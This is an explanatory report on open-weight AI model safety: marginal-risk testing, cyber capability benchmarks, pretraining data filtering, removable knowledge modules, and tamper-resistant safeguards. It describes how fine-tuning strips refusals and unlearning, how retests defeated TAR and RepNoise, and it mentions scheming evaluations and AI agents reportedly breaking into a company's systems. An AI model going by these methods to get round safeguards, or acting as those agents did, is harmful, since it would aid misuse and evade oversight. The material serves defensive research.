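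o3 was also a reassuring comparison at a particular moment. In July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had started treating its new ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology. That same month, Shanghai AI Lab, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged in its yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, though it wanted more detailed study before going further. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, took the firmer position that their title states.

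### A second worst-case test, with outsiders

Thinking Machines assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open models posed. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because the models could handle images and sound or were easy to customise.

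Thinking Machines staff ran the first set of tests, which covered weapons and hacking, direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of models that can operate other software. A separate test used text, images and audio in 17 languages. It paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, so a model that refused everything would do badly on the innocent half. The company found the results in line with those of other open-weight models.

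Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being evaluated.

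None of them found that Inkling had an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker than its rivals'.

Finally, Thinking Machines repeated the weapons and hacking tests on versions of both models that it had modified to comply with harmful requests. The modified versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

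This test was milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI's imagined attacker would have done next. Using outside testers is an advantage, since a company that wants to release a model has an interest in the result. But the post contains no scores and does not name the comparison models, so readers cannot check the claim of "comparable" results, whereas Wallace and colleagues published enough numbers for readers to dispute their conclusions.

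Thinking Machines also doesn't specify the attacker's skill or budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of open-weight models have largely neglected such details. It recommends that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they design a test. Otherwise a developer can choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. The right choice of attacker also depends on the model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need so much computing power to run and modify that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, at least while computing costs stay high.

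### How far behind are open models in cybersecurity?

Developers mostly compare a new open model with other models, so it helps to know how quickly the best open ones are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, published its first public analysis of this in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

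AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for a security worker with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with up to ten years, and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

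The longer test used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was released. So DeepSeek lagged by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's headline range describes only the best open model. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it can't solve a security problem or because it has lost track of a long plan.

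The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker who can afford one attempt with Opus 4.5 can afford dozens with DeepSeek, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

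Refusals barely affected these tests. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Kimi K3 arrived on 16 July, too late for that analysis. AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models.

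One of the tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and asks for working exploits. A model can earn partial credit, for instance by making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The last and most serious stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage in none of its 41 tries, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20.

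| Model | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, which the averages do not show. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the entire simulated attack, one of them in six of ten attempts and another in seven. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders or penalty for setting off alarms, and it contains a deliberately planted route to the end.

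The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions run with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between what the public can do with closed and open models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in these scores.

AISI treats the lag mainly as the time defenders have to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before a similar ability becomes available without safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that the agencies no longer expect to keep these abilities from malicious users. AISI was more cautious about the timing, and its figures do not predict when an open model will match the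 large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Raschka's estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December concerns general ability, so it doesn't settle the timing either.

### When small increases add up

In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 got through one of AISI's. The networks were different, so the results don't show exactly how much models had improved. But a promise to add little to the risk from existing open models allows a much riskier release after Kimi K3 than before it.

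The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases compound. Suppose that ten releases each raise the risk by 5% from its level just before the release. Together they raise it by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no developer approved an increase of more than 5%. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps while moving at the same speed.

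The problem is worse for open models because nobody can withdraw a release that turns out to be a mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without a clear jump at any one release, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

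Some companies have nonetheless written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found them, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen policies published by October 2025. Under its policy at the time, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI first concluded that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

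Companies can reply that if a dangerous ability is already available without safeguards, one company's extra caution may do little to reduce the total risk. This argument is persuasive when the new model and the existing one are equivalent and the attacker needs only one copy of either. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, because a second unsafe model can reach people the first did not. Williams and colleagues also point out that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths, and that a company can easily misjudge the abilities or safeguards of a competitor's model.

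Defenders can also keep risk from accumulating as it does in the example. If they cut the total by 5% after each of the ten releases, it would end slightly below where it started. Open models can help them do this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

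Developers need evidence to judge whether defenders will keep up, and comparing a model with the last one doesn't provide it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use: the world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or the most dangerous models already available. Developers would do better to report both. A comparison with the latest models shows what this release adds, while a fixed baseline would show the whole 63%. Someone must still decide how much added risk is too much. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a forum post about models that could help people make biological weapons, argues that the expected deaths from releasing such models would be high until defences improve, for example through better screening of DNA orders.

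### Matching the tests to the model

Few developers can afford to spend a million dollars on computing to imitate an attacker, and for many models the money would be wasted. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the testing to what the model can do. It sets out four approaches designed for open-weight models and compares them with the evaluations of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four and most satisfied none, so OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was far from typical.

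*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluators could start with light tests and move to heavier ones if the results are unclear, if the model scores too well for the test to be informative, or if the risk looks higher than expected. The heavier tests might use more realistic tasks, longer runs or extra tools. A small model that knows little biology might need only a short set of questions, while a model near Kimi K3's level would need a full worst-case test.

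How cautiously to release a model depends on more than its capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models may warrant different release policies if attackers have a ready substitute for only one, or if defenders can make better use of one than of the other.

Even a thorough test before release covers only the developer's version. Hubs also hold thousands of models that other people have modified, and Casper and colleagues note that testing how each one responds to further tampering would take a lot of computing power.

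## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model?

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Someone who downloads the model only has to change its behaviour back, which is quick. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a series of studies in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid safeguards that developers had added after the main training. (In each step, the training software adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples.)

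A developer can remove hazardous documents before pretraining, the long first round of training in which a model picks up most of its knowledge. If the model never learns the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more computing power, the right texts and enough expertise to choose them.

### From word list to classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used the material behind a public test called WMDP-Bio, whose makers had collected 24,453 relevant scientific papers.

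The main training set had about 410 million documents, so the first screen had to use little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list. To build it, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the papers, then check each term again for relevance. They kept the 6,178 terms for which hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of appearances in their labelled biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set.

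Many of the remaining documents were harmless, because the list included terms such as "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccines" that are common in ordinary medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a classifier as the second screen. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to score how likely a text was to contain hazardous material. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, since the same facts might appear in those forms on the web. They set a very low threshold for removal, about 0.01 out of 1, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

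Deleting every document the classifier flags reduces the amount of science in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

A single filter is rarely enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 documents, 100 are hazardous. The filter removes 95 of them along with 4,995 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless documents for each hazardous one. If a second filter with the same error rates checks the flagged documents, and only those it also flags are removed, the harmless losses fall sharply. Assuming the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, they remove about 90 hazardous documents and 250 harmless ones, fewer than three harmless documents for each hazardous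 one. But they miss about ten hazardous documents, compared with five for the first filter alone.

In a test, the real word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher proportion than on the web, so false alarms probably made up a much larger share of the documents it flagged in actual use.

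### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. A "strong" filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A "weak" filter treated that set the same way but added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science.

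A model can score above chance on the original WMDP-Bio questions without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

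| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice (chance 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options not shown (chance 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Filtering hardly changed their general abilities. Even the most computationally demanding version of the pipeline, which ran the classifier on both parts of the training data, used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, or about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

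To test how long the filtering would remain effective, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology. This matters for reckless use, because a company that adapts a filtered model for legal work can't accidentally restore hazardous knowledge the model never learned.

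Ten thousand steps is still not very many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data.

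O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That figure probably overstates the barrier, because it includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public archive. An attacker would mostly pay for someone who knows which papers to pick. But truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a stand-in designed for research.

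### Why other filters did less

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate, but it was too expensive to run on a whole training set. A much smaller fine-tuned model did nearly as well, so they used that. When they added Claude as a second check on the text the small model had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly *more* knowledge of weapons than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers.

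Chen and colleagues' best filter lowered the score of Anthropic's model on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. This removed a third of the model's score above chance (25%), with no significant loss on the harmless tests. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% on multiple choice and at least 84% on the harder version. However, Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, so there was less knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

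A developer can also rewrite unsafe text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find unsafe web text, then had a model rephrase it. One set of instructions has the model turn a page into a conversation in which a parent explains to a middle-school child why an idea is sensitive, and every sentence has to be safe when read alone. Maini and colleagues mainly wanted to give a model better habits, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a biology filter to keep a model from learning certain facts.

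This difference may explain why filtering toxic text has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with crimes, from almost any text, and may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. Detailed facts about viruses come from a few documents, so removing those documents has more effect. O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the facts with plausible falsehoods, but this failed because the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by familiarising them with the style of the questions.

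OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data, but this had no obvious effect in its worst-case test, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the others. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works depends on the details, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. They also see a pattern in which removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic.

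Other differences may have mattered as much. OpenAI gave its model a web browser, which could supply some of what the filter had removed. Its hypothetical attacker also had a far larger budget than O'Brien and colleagues, whose attacks ran for about 17 hours on two chips. Some of OpenAI's tests involved troubleshooting laboratory work, where a model with strong general reasoning can make some progress without having read the relevant papers. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these differences mattered most.

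### Finer filters and larger models

All these filters remove whole documents, so they discard the harmless parts of a mixed page and miss the occasional dangerous sentence in a page that is otherwise harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to mark medical words based on context, since "virus" may mean a computer virus, and replaced the marked words with a blank that the model learned nothing from.

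They repeated this with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th.

An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after this treatment as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues' results would suggest. Medical knowledge may be harder to remove than the biology of dangerous viruses because pieces of it appear in so many places.

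Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data has side effects. Some of the filtered models' answers to health questions were fluent but nonsensical, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford found that refusal training could still help. After token filtering, a model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, while refusing few other questions. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

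The evidence from protein models is less reassuring. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a pathogen. The usual safeguard is to remove viral proteins from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and found, as Rathi and Radford had, that this removal weakened larger models more. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost of this training rose with model size, but even the largest model needed at most 20 hours on a single chip, or about $80.

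These findings may not hold for the models people worry about most. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run. They also note that the web is in many languages, and O'Brien and colleagues' main training set was in English.

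### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model with the material and one without, but that would double training costs, the industry's largest expense. Several groups have tried to produce both versions from a single training run.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for the dangerous subject. When the model trained on text about that subject, only the reserved weights could change. When it trained on text that was clearly about something else, those weights were switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removed most of the knowledge. The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, because unlabelled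 hazardous text tends to change the reserved weights anyway.

The method was tested on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Learning everything else took about 6% more computing power. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after unlearning.

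In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of a model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off the virology module worked about as well as never having trained on virology. When half the training data had no labels, Roland and colleagues found that the modules isolated the knowledge much better than filtering did.

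The developer would delete the hazardous modules before publishing the weights and keep the full version on its own servers for approved laboratories. The public version would be no more useful to a virologist than a filtered model, but the developer could serve that virologist without training a second model.

There is little evidence so far that the deletion would survive an attack. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack would recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, notes that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

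These methods also require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted models that were already trained, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights. Like many large models, it consists partly of "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for each token. Jin and colleagues added new experts, used further training to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted those experts. They followed this with a light round of unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge that remained.

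The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, and the treated version scored 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the treated version's score rose only to 42.8%, whereas with the best of nine unlearning methods it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Qwen3.5 is also seven times the size of the largest model Roland and colleagues tested. But Jin and colleagues' procedure has the developer do this further training with the removable experts attached, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and then remove them. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The result is therefore better evidence that a developer can finish training a model safely than that the released model would resist a determined attacker.

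### Cleaning image collections

Developers of image models have to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, and in the early years some did not check it carefully enough. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, included links to such material. Child-protection organisations confirmed more than a thousand cases. Developers had used parts of the list to train image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models that people had already downloaded.

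Matching images against a database of known abuse images can't detect new ones. Detecting those requires a classifier, which is unusually hard to build because possessing the examples needed to train it is a crime in most countries. Developers have to work with the few organisations that are legally allowed to hold them.

Removing every abusive image from the training data would not be enough, because image models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model that has learned to depict children and adult sexual content may be able to produce abuse images without having seen any. Child-safety groups such as Thorn therefore advise developers to keep the two kinds of material apart. A general-purpose model trained without sexual content can still illustrate a school textbook, although an imprecise filter will also discard medical pictures and art. The separation is probably easier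 to undo than a lack of virology knowledge, because an attacker can easily find adult images to train the model on.

### What a filter can't remove

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. One safeguard added after pretraining stopped this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passage without a model. This is reassuring for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves understanding thirty papers and working out what they imply together.

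Hacking is hard to filter for a different reason: defenders and attackers look for flaws in code in much the same way, and any model that is good at programming has already learned much of this skill. Casper and colleagues list the overlap as an open problem, and Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues did isolate a cybersecurity module, but they built it from research papers and tested it on predicting similar text. Removing what a model has learned from texts about hacking may do little to stop it from finding flaws in code it is given.

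A model that reasons well enough might also work out the missing knowledge from what is left. A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether their method would still be useful once models could do this. The reply was that a closed model's developer could watch the reasoning and step in before it reached anything dangerous, and that making a model start from scratch at least forces the attacker to use more computing power. With open weights, nobody is in a position to watch, so the only remaining obstacle is the extra computing power, and the amount needed will probably fall as models improve.

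## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in code, are too useful or too widespread in the training data to filter out. A developer that releases a model with such an ability has to rely on the model refusing harmful requests, and ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, partly because it changes so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a study by Xiangyu Qi and others, found that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that.

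Fine-tuning is also fast in general. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use a standard result about the number of steps that training takes:

k ≥ (L × d)² / ε²

Here k is the number of training steps, and d is the distance from the model's current weights to weights that do the new task well. L measures how sharply the model's error can curve as the weights change (a larger L requires smaller steps), and ε is how close to finished the training has to be. A pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, including harmful ones, so d is small. Rosati and colleagues note that attempts to increase d have not worked.

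*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) set the ambitious goal of a safeguard that would make an attacker prefer to train a new model from scratch. If the attacker has few examples of the harmful task, the protected model should learn no more from them than a network with random weights would. If examples are plentiful, it should need as much computing power to learn the task as the random network. Pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so later researchers have mostly set easier goals.

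### Rehearsing the attack

Henderson and colleagues' method simulates the attack while the developer is still training the model. In each round, the training software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original weights to make such fine-tuning less effective, while preserving performance on a useful task.

They tried it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies in which they had replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". The useful task was to identify each person's profession, and the task to block was to identify their gender. After 50,000 rounds, attackers who could try 50 combinations of settings did about as badly with the protected model as with a random network. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block attackers who took up to 1,000. A simpler method that tried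 to erase the information without rehearsal had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model.

This test covered one narrow task on a tiny model, and the attackers had little data. The developer also has to know in advance which harm to block and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues warned that developers might trust such a mechanism too much, and expected attackers to learn to overcome some versions of it.

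Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first adds an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model to solve this problem, written here in simpler symbols:

minimise over θ: a × average[T(attack(θ))] + b × R(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
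- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. The average covers a set of attacks that the developer has chosen.
- T is the tamper-resistance loss, a score that is low when the attack has failed. For weapons knowledge, it is low when the attacked model is still very unsure which token comes next in a hazardous text.
- R is the retain loss, which is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and processes it internally much as it did before this training.
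- a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, and calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result would take too much computing power. As an approximation, Tamirisa and colleagues calculated which changes would improve T in the attacked copy, then made those changes to the original model.

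The choice of training objective mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with Llama, the model learned to make the error rise sharply for the first few steps, but then the attacker recovered. When they trained for uncertainty instead, the model eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

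The table gives their main results for biology, with two earlier safeguards for comparison. The last column averages results from 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazard-related biology before attacks | Hazard-related biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
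| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of its effect on average, but the model's general knowledge score fell by almost 13 points. TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

### What went wrong with the tests

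An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In December 2024, a team from Princeton and Google that included Henderson published a retest of TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. Its developers, led by Domenic Rosati, had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

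The original RepNoise tests always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack could only give the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. A real attacker can do the same and keep the best result. In some settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, two of which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported as complete failures. In the best of five runs, each attack raised the model's score on hazard-related biology above 60%.

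The original tests also covered too few variations. Small changes to the attackers' training set-up broke both defences more reliably, and these attacks were still of the type that the defences were meant to resist.

The average result that Tamirisa and colleagues reported hid some of this. It covered the 28 "adversaries" they counted at the time, but 20 of these used the same basic approach on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used a kind of fine-tuning that the researchers already knew could defeat TAR, so these barely affected the average, even though an attacker would choose one of them.

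Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the first tests had missed. The TAR model often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with gibberish. Its score on school-level maths problems fell from 74% to 5%. On one test of general harmful requests, it complied with 19%, up from 4%, perhaps because the new training had damaged the old refusals.

The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thanks several members of Qi's team for discussions. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but they want developers to state exactly what a safeguard has withstood. They compare this to household safe ratings, where a TL-15 label certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools.

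### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

TAR's safeguard against weapons knowledge is a form of unlearning. The developer collects one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. The developer then uses training to make the model worse at predicting the first set, or to scramble its internal response to those texts, while trying to keep its performance on the second set steady.

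The term "unlearning" implies that the knowledge is gone, but Qi and colleagues found signs that it was not. An early TAR model scored no better than chance on hazard-related biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness, but it couldn't reliably explain microbiology.

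The other sign was that the second version's score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text it was supposed to retain, which should not have contained the forgotten material. Unrelated text could not have restored the knowledge if it had really been removed. RepNoise had the same problem, as a hundred harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

Other researchers have found that unlearned knowledge returns quickly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in an abstract that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues say this takes fewer than 100 examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% in earlier tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for far longer.

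A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), offers an explanation based on a common unlearning method called NPO. Training with NPO stops at weights where the unlearning works, but even a slight change to those weights can undo it. One remedy is to look for weights where the unlearning would survive the worst small change an attacker could make. This is similar to TAR's rehearsal, but it uses a small shift in the weights instead of a full attack.

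*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that how hard it is to recover unwanted knowledge depends more on which weights developers change than on how far they move them. The best weights to change are those that the unwanted knowledge depends on and useful knowledge does not. A large change to other weights can look like strong protection when it has only broken the model, making it useless to attackers and legitimate users alike.

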